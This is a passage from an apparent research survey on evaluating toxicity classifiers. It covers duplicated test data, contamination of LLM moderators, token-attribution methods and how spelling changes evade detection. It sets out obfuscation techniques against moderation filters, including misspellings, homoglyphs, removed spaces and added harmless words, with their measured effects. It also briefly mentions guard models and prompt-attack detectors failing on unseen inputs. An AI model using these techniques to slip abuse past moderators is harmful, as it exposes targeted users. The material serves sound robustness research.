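| With the 50 copies, without training on the remark | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0.40 |

The classifier's verdicts on the other 1,000 comments are the same in every row. Recognising one string raises F1 by 0.27 on this test set, but would not help on a site where nobody posts that string. Fifty copies of a harmless template that the model correctly passes would have left F1 at 0.50, because F1 ignores true negatives, though accuracy would have risen slightly.

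Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, ran the removal test on real data. They trained transformers on 19 social media datasets, deleted every training post that matched a test post, and trained again without changing the test sets. In a further version, they also deleted near-copies. The table gives their results for five offensive-language datasets and for Twitter 16, a small collection of rumours. The second column shows the share of posts that remain distinct after usernames and links are replaced with placeholders.

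| Dataset | Distinct posts | F1, all training posts | F1, exact copies removed | F1, near-copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 98.0% | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.830 |
| TBO | 99.9% | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| OLID | 99.5% | 0.764 | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| Founta | 87.3% | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.859 |
| HatEval | 98.3% | 0.782 | 0.804 | 0.802 |
| Twitter 16 (rumours) | 93.0% | 0.626 | 0.519 | 0.430 |

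Removing exact copies significantly lowered F1 on Twitter 16, even allowing for its small test set of about 160 tweets. None of the changes on the offensive-language datasets was statistically significant, and F1 hardly moved on the Founta tweets, where about one post in eight is a surplus copy. Mu and colleagues conclude that duplicates inflated the scores on 14 of the 19 datasets, but removing exact copies produced a significant fall on only five.

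The difference is likely because readers can seldom tell from a rumour's wording whether it is true, so remembering the label of an earlier copy helps a model a lot. On the misinformation datasets, the models classified about 99% of the duplicated test posts correctly. A repeated insult usually contains words that identify it as an insult, so a model can classify it without having seen a copy.

The near-copy figures need some caution. The researchers used a threshold of 20 on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. If that means 20 changes, any two posts shorter than 20 characters count as near-copies even when they have nothing in common. Copies can also do harm when labellers gave them different labels. The paper shows two identical tweets labelled differently in another dataset. Such conflicts, or chance, might explain why HatEval's F1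 rose after the deletions.

Clean splits don't guarantee that a classifier will work on other datasets. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes an experiment by Arango and colleagues in which leading models trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets did very poorly on HatEval. Copied posts made little difference to the scores on either dataset, so the failure must have other causes, such as the football vocabulary and the handful of prolific authors described earlier. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) found that deliberately harder splits lowered performance even within a single dataset, and that some models stopped predicting one of the classes.

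*HateDay* (2024) found that detectors performed far worse on randomly drawn tweets than on academic datasets. Much of the drop came from detectors giving very high hate scores to tweets that were offensive but not hateful. This failure to generalise can be explained without memorised phrases.

### Scoring what machines write

Most toxicity classifiers were trained on human posts, but researchers also use them, including Perspective, to score text from language models. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, argue that classifiers misjudge this text because it differs from their training data. This is plausible because a classifier that relies on swear words and angry punctuation has few cues for detecting contempt for a group when it is expressed in tidy prose. Generated text also has its own stock phrases, including refusals, that rarely appear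 in comment sections.

However, their experiments don't measure the effect. They trained one BERT model on Wikipedia comments and another on ToxiGen, a collection of about 251,000 statements about minority groups that the language model GPT-3 generated. They tested each model on held-out text from its own dataset, so neither was trained on human writing and then tested on machine writing. The models reached 92.9% and 84.5% accuracy respectively. The lower accuracy on ToxiGen doesn't show that machine text is harder to classify, because ToxiGen is evenly split between toxic and harmless statements. Always choosing the more common label would score 50% there and about 90% on the Wikipedia comments.

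Furniturewala and Zubiaga also report that Perspective's accuracy on ToxiGen was only 40%, worse than a coin toss. Perspective was trained on human comments and ToxiGen's statements are machine-written, so this result is more relevant to whether machine authorship causes errors. But ToxiGen was built with a text-generation tool that lowered Perspective's accuracy, and its statements mostly contain no open insults. Some of the errors may come from that indirectness, which also occurs in human writing. To isolate the effect of machine authorship, researchers would have to score human and machine comments that match in topic, directness and labelling rules.

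### Whether LLM moderators have seen the tests

Test items appearing in the training data are a larger problem for LLM moderators, because developers train language models on huge amounts of web text and many toxicity datasets have been public for years. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, including through scraped dataset files, blog posts that discuss the items, and examples used in fine-tuning. Paraphrases and translations of test items count as well as exact copies.

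The recent evidence is suggestive at best. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the guard model with the best overall accuracy fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones. The drop is consistent with exposure to the published prompts, but the new ones also differed in kind. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a sharper contrast for a detector of prompt attacks, which are inputs meant to manipulate a language model. Its F1 was 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 examples it had not seen. A score of exactly zero makes memorisation a less convincing explanation, since a detector that could not rely on memorised examples should still catch some attacks. The unseen examples may simply have been a different kind of text.

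*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) concedes that contamination may inflate some hate speech results, and that outsiders can't determine how contaminated closed models are because they can't inspect the training data. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), the usual statistical signs of contamination barely separate texts in a modern model's training data from texts outside it, and small changes of wording can change the result.

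Rewording the test items isn't a complete safeguard either. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which training on masked or otherwise altered test examples raised scores almost as much as training on clean text from the same domain. If a classifier scores as well on reworded items, its score may still come partly from training on the originals.

Speech recognition research has a more direct method. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) compared language models trained with and without leaked test sentences. The contaminated models gave the leaked sentences a higher probability and other sentences a lower one, and adding more training text did not weaken the effect. The same comparison for a toxicity test would require training a moderation model twice, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. They can instead collect comments posted after the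 model's training cutoff and have people label them under the same rules as the old test.

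## Reviewing the tokens behind a score

Word counts show which tokens a classifier could have learned to rely on, but not which ones it uses, and they did not reveal the "redirect talk:" template. Attribution methods analyze the classifier's predictions, giving each token in a comment a number that estimates how much it contributed to the prediction. The tokens with the highest numbers are the key tokens of that prediction. If "!" is a key token in one wrongly flagged comment, that could be chance, but if it is a key token in hundreds of them, the classifier probably relies on it.

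### How a token gets its number

The simplest method is occlusion, which deletes one token, or replaces it with a blank placeholder, and scores the comment again. The drop in the score is the token's attribution. The invented classifier scored "You naïve idiots" at 0.80, and at 0.12 without "idiots", so the attribution of "idiots" is 0.68.

Occlusion misleads when two tokens do the same job. Suppose that another classifier scores four versions of a comment like this:

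| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| "stupid idiot" | 0.95 |
| "stupid" alone | 0.90 |
| "idiot" alone | 0.90 |
| Neither word | 0.05 |

Removing either insult barely changes the score, because the other remains. Each insult gets an attribution of 0.05, although together they raise the score by 0.90.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this. The method adds the tokens one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. "Idiot" raises the score by 0.85 when it comes first and by 0.05 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. "Stupid" also gets 0.45, and the two values sum to the full rise of 0.90. A comment of 20 tokens has more than a million possible versions, which makes exact values slow to compute, so programs estimate them from a sample of the versions.

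LIME also scores altered copies of the text, each with a random set of tokens masked. It then fits a linear model that predicts a copy's score from the tokens that remain. A token's coefficient in that model is its attribution. If all four versions above are weighted equally, both words again get 0.45. LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, which lowers both attributions in this example.

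A neural network represents each token internally as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Gradient methods compute the gradient, which measures how quickly the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. The gradient norm reduces each token's gradient to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is fast because one pass through the model covers every token. But the norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish a token that raised the toxicity score from one that lowered it.

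Gradients can also be small when a model is very confident. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a path from an uninformative baseline to the real comment. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, give the formula as

attribution of token i = (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∇ᵢ f( b + (k/m)(x − b) ) · (xᵢ − bᵢ)

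Here x is the comment's embeddings and b is the baseline, such as all zeros or a row of placeholder tokens. The model's output is f, its gradient for token i is ∇ᵢ, and the path has m steps.

The two insults show what the averaging does. Let s and t be the amounts of "stupid" and "idiot", each between 0 and 1. A smooth function that matches all four scores is

f = 0.05 + 0.85s + 0.85t − 0.80st

The gradient for "idiot" is 0.85 − 0.80s. At the full comment, where s = 1, the gradient is 0.05, the same misleading figure that occlusion gave. If both amounts rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient falls steadily from 0.85 to 0.05. Its average is 0.45, which is the Shapley value. In a real network, the methods often disagree, and the choice of baseline can change the result greatly.

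### From one comment to a review

One comment's key tokens say little about the classifier as a whole. Key-token review collects them over many predictions:

1. Choose difficult comments, such as those the classifier got wrong.
2. Extract the key tokens of each prediction.
3. Count which tokens recur.
4. Set aside the words that are truly abusive.
5. Judge whether each remaining token ought to affect the score.
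6. Mask or insert each suspect and measure how the predictions change.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used a similar procedure on the Davidson tweets. They pooled the attribution scores from misclassified tweets and excluded every word in a hate speech lexicon. The most important remaining tokens were the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". All six passed the masking test described earlier.

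They say the biggest challenge is assembling the difficult examples, because reviewers can find only what those examples contain. If the sample had no comment about football, a reviewer would not discover that the classifier treats "football" as a sign of abuse.

Setting aside abusive words makes the list much shorter, but it can also hide errors. Ebert and colleagues give the example of a comment that used a swear word to call the basketball player Kobe Bryant the best ever. Their classifier flagged the comment, and the swear word was its top key token. Filtering with a lexicon would have removed that word before anyone looked at it, even though the classifier had given it too much weight.

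In a newer variant, *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a language model for part of the work. They gave it a classifier's misclassified comments along with the wrong predictions, and asked it to name the words responsible and then sort them into groups. But the language model can't see inside the classifier, so it can only name words that look suspicious. The researchers also deleted common stop words from its answers, which tidies the lists but would discard tokens such as "the" and "you", which Pezeshkpour and colleagues found to matter. To check the groups, Garg, Singh and colleagues measured how strongly toxicity predictions depended on concepts such as insult and threat in comments containing the listed words. This measure covers the whole comment, so another word in it could be responsible for a high figure.

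### Key tokens in the training data

Attribution scores cover only the comment being scored. Training-feature attribution, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues introduced, searches the training data for the origin of a prediction. It first estimates which training examples would change the prediction most if they counted for slightly more in training. It then highlights the tokens in those examples that account for this influence.

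In their example, a classifier wrongly calls the harmless tweet "yo! that's sick" toxic. One training example that influenced this prediction might be "shut up!". A moderator would probably blame the words "shut up", which are rude but don't occur in the tweet. Highlighting the exclamation mark shows the moderator what the two texts share.

The researchers read the influential examples for the misclassified Davidson tweets without highlights and noticed nothing that explained the errors. They then added the highlights and counted the top tokens, which were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Four of these were not among the top tokens from the misclassified tweets themselves.

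The six versions of training-feature attribution don't perform equally well. The researchers tested them on 100 film reviews that each contained a numerical rating, after confirming that the model used the ratings. Ordinary integrated gradients put a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens for 78% of the reviews. The six versions did so for 48% to 99% of them. Three beat integrated gradients, one tied and two did worse.

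They also ran a small user study to find out whether people could use the results. They planted neutral adjectives, common first names or gendered pronouns in film reviews so that these words effectively determined the labels in training but were useless in the test reviews. Nine graduate students who had worked with similar models each did three tasks, with a different method and a different type of planted word each time. In each task they saw ten misclassified reviews and could type in their own sentences to see how the model responded.

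| What the students saw | Planted artifacts identified | Model queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples alone | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The students given only influential examples mostly gave up early, because they had to read whole reviews and guess what made them influential. The gap between the other two methods could be due to chance, since it rests on nine sessions with each. Even with the best method, students missed more than half of the planted artifacts. They had experience with such models and knew they were looking for words that correlated with the labels, so a moderator without that background might find fewer.

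### Inserting key tokens and finding neighbours

Ebert and colleagues measured how much key tokens change a classifier's scores. They used the gradient norm to find the five most important tokens in each Wikipedia comment for the BERT classifier described earlier. They then averaged these importance scores over all the toxic training comments to find the ten most important terms. In one test, they inserted each term at a random position in 10,000 harmless comments. In another, they masked it in the toxic test comments. For comparison, they repeated both tests with the ten terms with the highest PMI for the toxic label and with 13 identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim".

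| Source of the terms | Change when inserted | Change when masked |
|---|---|---|
| Key tokens | +0.41 | −0.34 |
| PMI | +0.31 | −0.22 |
| Identity terms | +0.06 | −0.12 |

The figures are average changes in the probability that the comment is toxic. Key tokens had the largest effect in both tests, so they showed what changes this classifier's score better than word counts did. The list consisted of swear words and insults such as "stupid" and "idiot", so their large effect doesn't make them spurious. To look for spurious features, a reviewer would exclude these words and repeat the test with the remaining tokens.

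The small average effect for identity terms isn't entirely reassuring either, because the effect varied from term to term and inserting a term at random doesn't show how the model treats it in sentences people write. The same model gave a toxicity probability of 0.85 to a comment saying that something was disrespectful to gay people and everyone else. The researchers grouped the 487 test comments containing the word "gay" by their key tokens and found clusters of harmless comments in which words such as "LGBT" and "sexuality" were also key tokens. These words may help the classifier recognise a neutral discussion, but a comment about ordinary life would not get that help.

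The researchers also worked backward from individual errors. They sampled 200 misclassified comments and picked out 28 whose predictions made no sense to a reader. For each one, they retrieved the five training comments with the most similar key tokens among those whose label matched the wrong prediction. For a comment wrongly flagged as toxic, they retrieved only training comments labeled toxic.

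One puzzling comment was "fine with me", followed by a stray "ck". The classifier labelled it toxic, with "ck" as the top key token. The comment's neighbours contained swear words that the writers had broken up with punctuation, which left "ck" as a separate token. The classifier had apparently learned to associate "ck" with abuse. This probably helps it catch some disguised swearing, but it can also flag a harmless comment where the letters appear for another reason.

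The neighbours provided a possible explanation for 22 of the 28 errors, compared with 20 for searching by PMI and 9 and 6 for two methods based on the model's internal representations of the text. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that "puzzling" and "explained" are subjective judgements and that the difference between 22 and 20 may not be significant. Each explanation also remains a hypothesis until someone deletes the fragment and scores the comment again.

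### Do the scores find the right tokens?

Nobody knows for certain which tokens an ordinary classifier relied on, so it is hard to tell whether an attribution method found the right ones. Bastings and colleagues got around this by inserting invented tokens into a fraction of the training texts and setting the labels to match. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In a harder one, the token counted only if a second token was also present. In the third, the label depended on which of two tokens came first.

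A test confirmed that the models had learned the rule. On texts where nothing else predicted the label, models trained with the planted tokens were almost always right, while models trained without them were right half the time, no better than guessing. The planted tokens therefore explain those predictions, and a good attribution method should rank them at the top.

The table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, for the Wikipedia toxicity data. The three figures in each group are for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads text one token at a time.

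| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Gradient, entries averaged | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |

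The gradient norm was almost perfect at finding planted tokens on BERT but poor on the LSTM, while integrated gradients showed nearly the opposite pattern. Averaging the entries of a token's gradient, instead of taking the norm, ruined the results on BERT, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. LIME found single tokens in both models but did much worse when two tokens mattered together. A method that finds single tokens on one classifier may therefore fail on another classifier or on pairs of tokens.

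According to Bastings and colleagues, the user study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues used averaged versions of the gradient and integrated gradients, which are weak settings for BERT. Better settings might have raised the students' success with either method, so the study is poor evidence of how well attribution can work.

The planted-token test has limits too. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers tested neither occlusion nor Shapley values. The planted tokens also determined the label completely, which real spurious features rarely do. Ebert and colleagues, who chose the gradient norm because of these results, grouped film reviews by key tokens. One group contained all 227 reviews with planted tokens and no others. With real numerical ratings, the best group contained only half of the 245 reviews that had one. Most of the missing reviews had at most one digit among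 their top five tokens. Perhaps the model did not use the rating in those reviews, or perhaps it did and the attribution scores failed to reflect this.

Newer comparisons on toxicity data haven't settled which method to trust. Dhara and Sheth applied Shapley values and integrated gradients to their RoBERTa classifier. Shapley values concentrated on a few explicit words, while integrated gradients spread attribution over many tokens. For one harmless comment that the model labeled non-toxic with 99.7% confidence, the top tokens under integrated gradients included "away", "war", "to" and "http". Dhara and Sheth interpret the wider spread as sensitivity to context, but it could equally be noise, given how poorly integrated gradients did on BERT, a similar model. They discuss selected examples and don't measure how often the two methods disagree. They also mention a baseline without specifying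 it, though the planted-token results suggest the choice matters.

A list of key tokens can't show every pattern a classifier learns. Ebert and colleagues' grouping misses reactions to word order, a token's position and the length of a comment. If long comments in the training data were mostly harmless, a classifier might learn to give them low scores, and no individual token would be responsible. Attribution also gives each token only one number, which doesn't show how tokens interact. For the sentence about a "brown" man that Xiang and colleagues examined, the list would include "brown" but wouldn't show that its score depended on a noun several words earlier.

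### Comparing key tokens with human judgement

A reviewer who has to judge thousands of key tokens could get help from data in which people have marked the abusive parts of a text. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, built such a dataset from 11,035 toxic posts in Civil Comments. For each post, three crowd workers highlighted the words that made it toxic. A character counted as part of a toxic span if at least two of them had marked it. In "What if his opinion is that most other commenters are idiots?", the span is "idiots".

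The workers often disagreed. In a separate check, five people marked the same 87 posts and reached a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.48. On the 31 posts that all five considered toxic, agreement rose to 0.65. About 5,000 of the 11,035 posts had no agreed span, sometimes because the workers had marked different words and sometimes because the abuse was in the message as a whole, as it can be when a sarcastic post demeans a group of people without using an insulting word.

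Pavlopoulos and colleagues compared these spans with the attention scores of classifiers trained only on whole-post labels. Attention scores are weights a network uses to combine information from different tokens. The researchers also trained other models directly on the marked spans.

| Method | F1 against human spans |
|---|---|
| Best model trained on marked spans | 0.63 |
| LSTM attention | 0.58 |
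| BERT attention | 0.49 |
| List of words marked in the training posts | 0.41 |

The researchers call the attention results surprisingly good, but a method scores a perfect 1 on a post with no agreed span if it highlights nothing. Roughly 45% of the posts have no span, so a program that never highlighted anything would score about 0.45. BERT's attention scores barely higher than that, and the word list scores lower. BERT was also much better than the LSTM at separating toxic from harmless posts, so a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily produce highlights closer to what people mark.

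A bigger difficulty with using human spans as an answer key is that they mark the words that make a post abusive to a reader, while an attribution score should show what the classifier used. If a classifier relies on exclamation marks, a correct attribution method will highlight them and agree poorly with the human spans. That disagreement is useful for key-token review, because a key token that people rarely mark is worth checking, provided that the attribution method has already passed a test such as planted tokens. The dataset contains only posts that the original raters considered toxic, so it has no spans for harmless comments that a classifier flags, where every key token is suspect.

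In *ToxiTrace*, Li, Shou and colleagues (2026) tried to make a classifier's key tokens match human spans more closely. They worked with Chinese, where the standard models read one character at a time and an insult usually takes several, so ordinary key tokens are often fragments of a word. They compared several methods on 2,533 comments with marked spans, counting a highlight as correct if it overlapped with more than half of the span. LIME reached an F1 of 0.39, attention 0.38, a gradient method 0.52 and integrated gradients 0.59. Integrated gradients beat the gradient method here, whereas the gradient norm was far better at finding tokens planted in BERT. This may be partly because matching a human's highlights and finding what a model relies on are different tasks.

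Selecting continuous stretches of high-scoring characters, instead of the top 15% wherever they occurred, raised the gradient method's F1 to 0.65. Li and colleagues then used a language model to mark probable toxic spans in the training comments and penalised the classifier for large gradients outside those spans. This raised F1 to 0.78, close to the 0.80 the language model scored when it marked spans itself.

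Training a model to produce better-looking highlights could teach it to hide what it uses. Li and colleagues therefore masked the highlighted spans and found that their model's confidence that the text was toxic fell further than an ordinary model's did. Masking the same number of random characters slightly raised average confidence, from 0.887 to 0.902. The highlighted characters evidently matter to the model. But masking an insult should lower the score of any sound classifier, so the test can't rule out that the model also relies on something irrelevant outside the highlights.

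### When the abuse produces no key token

Key-token review works well for false positives because something in the comment pushed the score up. If a classifier flags "Great article!!!", a good attribution method will highlight the exclamation marks, and a reviewer can see that they shouldn't matter. A missed insult is harder to explain because nothing in the comment raised the score much.

Suppose a respelling turns "idiots" into an unknown token with a weight of zero, so the invented classifier gives "You naïve idiots" a score of only 0.12. Occlusion now gives "you" an attribution of 0.03, "naïve" 0.02 and the disguised insult 0. A list of key tokens would put "you" first and the word that caused the error last.

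The missed comments in Dhara and Sheth's test also had weak attribution scores spread over many tokens. The abuse in those comments was indirect rather than misspelled, but in both cases the classifier doesn't associate any particular token with abuse. Missed abuse is easier to diagnose when a token lowers the score, as the hashtag "gamergate" might in a classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients can give such a token a negative attribution score, but the gradient norm can't, although it did best on BERT in the planted-token test.

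People who rely on highlights may also become worse at spotting abuse. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, showed Wikipedia comments to 480 crowd workers and asked them to guess what share of people would call each comment toxic, with four options from a small minority to a large majority. Some workers saw only the comment, while others also saw a classifier's prediction, its highlights or both. The researchers deliberately included many comments the classifier had got wrong, to see whether highlights would help people notice the errors.

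Highlights alone did not make workers more accurate. Workers without any help chose the right answer for 54.4% of the comments, and those who saw only the highlights did so for 51.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The highlights did change the type of mistake workers made. The share of harmless comments that they called toxic fell from 17.9% to 13.3%, but the share of toxic comments that they called harmless rose from 27.6% to 35.3%. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and paid less attention to the rest. Their classifier usually highlighted nothing in a comment that it classified as harmless, and workers were less inclined to question missing highlights than visible ones.

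The one clear benefit of highlights was speed. Workers took 10.2 seconds per comment with no help, 11.9 seconds when they saw a prediction, and 10.0 seconds when they saw a prediction with highlights. Highlights from a simple list of toxic words did about as well as those from the neural network. The crowd workers judged one comment at a time, whereas developers would look for a token that recurs in hundreds of errors, so the experiment isn't evidence against using key-token review to find spurious features. It does suggest that moderators are more likely to let a disguised insult through when it has no highlights.

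Li and colleagues say that ToxiTrace doesn't address disguised abuse, such as insults written with similar-sounding characters. To find out whether a disguise caused a low score, a researcher has to score the same comment in ordinary spelling and compare the two scores.

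## Why altered spellings lower the score

"You idiiot" is as insulting as "you idiot", and most people understand it at once. A toxicity classifier can score the two very differently because it looks words up in a vocabulary, and a small change in spelling can lead to a different entry or none.

### How people read damaged words

Readers register the letters of a word, and their order, only approximately. *Raeding with the fingres* describes experiments in which people decide whether a string of letters is a word. They mistake "jugde", which swaps two letters of "judge", for the real word more easily than "jupte", which replaces those two letters with new ones. Researchers have found this effect in languages as different as English, Thai and Hebrew, and a similar one when two Chinese characters change places.

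People are flexible about letter shapes too. *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable?* describes experiments in which a string appears briefly just before a word. "M4T3R1AL" helps people recognise "MATERIAL" more than "M6T8R26L" does, because 4, 3 and 1 look like the letters they replace.

Some spelling changes alter a word more than others. *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex* models how the brain represents written words, and in that model swapping two middle letters of "forget" alters the word less than swapping the first two. Spaces between words help readers but aren't essential, since Latin originally had none, according to *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading*.

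People may not notice the misspellings. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, gave ten people three seconds to look for typing errors in each of 100 sentences. On average, they noticed an error in the word most important to a classifier in about 16 sentences. They noticed errors in 41 sentences when there were five in unimportant words, such as "it" and "the", and in 19 when there were five in important words. They may have missed some errors because time was short, not because the misspelled words were easy to read.

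### "Idiot" and "idiiot" as tokens

A vocabulary has no equivalent tolerance for altered spellings. The number a classifier assigns to "idiot" is a position in a list, and it is no closer to the number for a similar spelling than to the number for "umbrella".

| Vocabulary | "idiot" | "idiiot" |
|---|---|---|
| Word | idiot | unknown |
| Subword | idiot | id / ii / ot |
| Character | i / d / i / o / t | i / d / i / i / o / t |

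A classifier with a fixed word vocabulary replaces any word outside that vocabulary with the unknown token. An insult spelled with an extra letter therefore gets the same token as rare surnames, technical terms and foreign words, and the classifier learns one weight for all of them. If most of these words appeared in harmless training comments, the unknown token becomes a spurious feature that lowers the toxicity score.

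In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) ran five hate speech detectors on tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Four of them correctly passed between 23% and 40% of the tweets, while the fifth passed 89%. The fifth passed so many because its small vocabulary lacked more than 40% of the words in an average tweet, and it had learned to associate the unknown token with harmless text. This made it look far better than the others at telling offensive tweets from hateful ones.

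A subword tokenizer splits "idiiot" into pieces, and the table shows one plausible split. "Id" might have occurred mostly in comments about identity cards, and "ii" in place names such as Pompeii, neither of which has much to do with insults. A fragment can also raise the score, as "ck" and "nt" did in the errors described earlier, so a misspelling doesn't always help an abusive writer.

*CharBERT* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2020) measured how often a misspelling changes the way BERT's vocabulary splits a word. When one random letter was removed from each noun in a collection of text, about 78% of the nouns split into completely different subwords. "Backhand" normally splits into "back" and "hand", but without the "k" it becomes "b", "ach" and "and". Most of these changes were unavoidable, because about 72% of the nouns had been single tokens, and a word that has lost a letter can't keep a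 token that contains it. Common words are the most likely to have a token of their own, so a misspelling can disrupt a familiar insult more than a rare one that was already split.

Sun and colleagues tested how typing errors affect a BERT model that sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. The model was right 92.9% of the time. One error in the word that most influenced the prediction reduced its accuracy to 69.0%, while an error in the least influential word reduced it only to 91.7%. These figures are close to a worst case, because a program tried many possible errors in the chosen word and looked for one that reversed the prediction. In one sentence, "inspire" became "inspird", which BERT split into "ins", "pi" and "rd". Extra letters did the least harm of the error types they compared, since some of them leave the word's original pieces in place. For example, "robustnesss"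 still contains "robust" and "ness", followed by an extra "s".

According to *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, those that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors, while those that use smaller units split a word and its misspelling more consistently.

Fragmentation doesn't fully explain how newer models behave. Language models can learn something about spelling even though their input doesn't show the letters inside each token. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) describes a program that recovered a surprising amount of each token's spelling using only the model's internal representation of it. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested correctly spelled text that had been split into single characters. Models with only basic training on web text gave incoherent answers, but models further trained to follow instructions did much better. An unusual split alone therefore doesn't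 necessarily defeat an LLM moderator. A misspelling also changes the letters, however, and *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) found that typing errors still affected large language models, though larger ones resisted them better.

### What a writer can change

Typing errors are only one way to alter a comment. The types below differ in what they disturb.

| What changes | How | Mild example |
|---|---|---|
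| Letters | Letters are extra, missing, swapped or replaced | "idiiot" |
| Word boundaries | Spaces or punctuation marks appear or disappear | "youidiot" |
| Character codes | A homoglyph, which looks like the original character but has a different code, replaces it | "idiot" with a Cyrillic letter in place of one "i" |
| Sound | The new spelling sounds like the old one | "krazy" |
| Layout | Colour, bold type or position shows readers where the message is | An insult in bold letters scattered through a harmless sentence |
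| Surrounding words | The insult stays as it was, with harmless text around it | "You idiot. Lovely weather." |

The first three types mostly produce unknown tokens or fragments. A homoglyph can affect even a classifier that reads bytes, because a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes where the Latin one takes one. A change by sound can produce another ordinary word, such as "brake" for "break". The classifier's input is then a familiar token with its own associations, and nothing marks it as unusual. Layout changes can spread the message over the text in pieces that no tokeniser would join, although some human readers will miss it too. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), people missed a fifth to a quarter of the toxic phrases in some styles.

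Other writing systems need different categories of obfuscation. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) has a separate category for transliteration, which includes writing Korean words in Latin letters. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a Chinese test set, focuses on the shapes of characters and treats substitutions by sound as a separate problem. It also distinguishes changes to the words that determine the label from changes to the surrounding text, which mattered a great deal in the film-review test.

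### The first tests

Jigsaw launched Perspective's public demonstration page on 23 February 2017. Four days later, according to the University of Washington, researchers there posted *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017). They took nine abusive sample comments from the page and misspelled the abusive words by hand. In a comment about climate change, replacing "idiot" with "idiiot" cut the toxicity score from 84% to 20%. The average score across all nine comments fell from 85% to 14%.

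Nine comments are too few to estimate how often a misspelling would work. The researchers also assumed an adversary who keeps trying changes until the score drops, and they noted that Perspective was somewhat robust to random changes.

The researchers also found that a change that lowered the score in one sentence lowered it in others, which would be expected if "idiiot" produced the same uninformative tokens everywhere. Most misspelled and random words received a score of 34%, perhaps because the model replaced them all with a single unknown token. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no access to the model.

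Adding "not" to the original comments, so that "you're an idiot" became "you're not an idiot", lowered the average score only from 85% to 76%. Perspective apparently relied so heavily on the abusive word that the score stayed high when the sentence denied the insult and fell when the insult was only respelled.

Gröndahl and colleagues ran a larger test a year later. They rebuilt seven hate speech detectors from earlier research, two using runs of characters and five using words, and trained them on Wikipedia comments and several collections of tweets, including those of Davidson and colleagues and of Waseem and Hovy. They then automatically altered the hateful test comments in six ways. The table gives the range of F1 scores for the hateful class.

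| Change to the hateful comments | Two character-based detectors | Five word-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43–0.76 |
| Typing errors | 0.55–0.60 | 0.23–0.40 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.00–0.19 |
| Spaces inserted into words | 0.75 | 0.04–0.43 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Common English words added | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.64 |
| Words from harmless training comments added | 0.47–0.48 | 0.01–0.50 |

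Removing the spaces turned each comment into one long unknown token, so the word-based detectors missed virtually all of the hate speech. In *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for "love"*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, Gröndahl calls this the most powerful change. That is true for the word-based detectors, but adding words did more damage to the character-based ones.

Misspellings hurt the character-based detectors less because a misspelled word keeps many of its short runs of letters. "Idiot" contains the three-letter runs "idi", "dio" and "iot", and "idiiot" still contains the first and last.

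Gröndahl and colleagues didn't ask readers whether they could understand the altered comments. They acknowledge that text without spaces is clearly harder to read, but argue that an abusive writer mainly wants the message to get through, even if the target has to work to read it. In a bachelor's thesis, Wunderlin (2022) tested two German detectors on similarly altered text. These detectors did better than the 2018 models, but very simple changes still affected them strongly, especially changes to the whole sentence.

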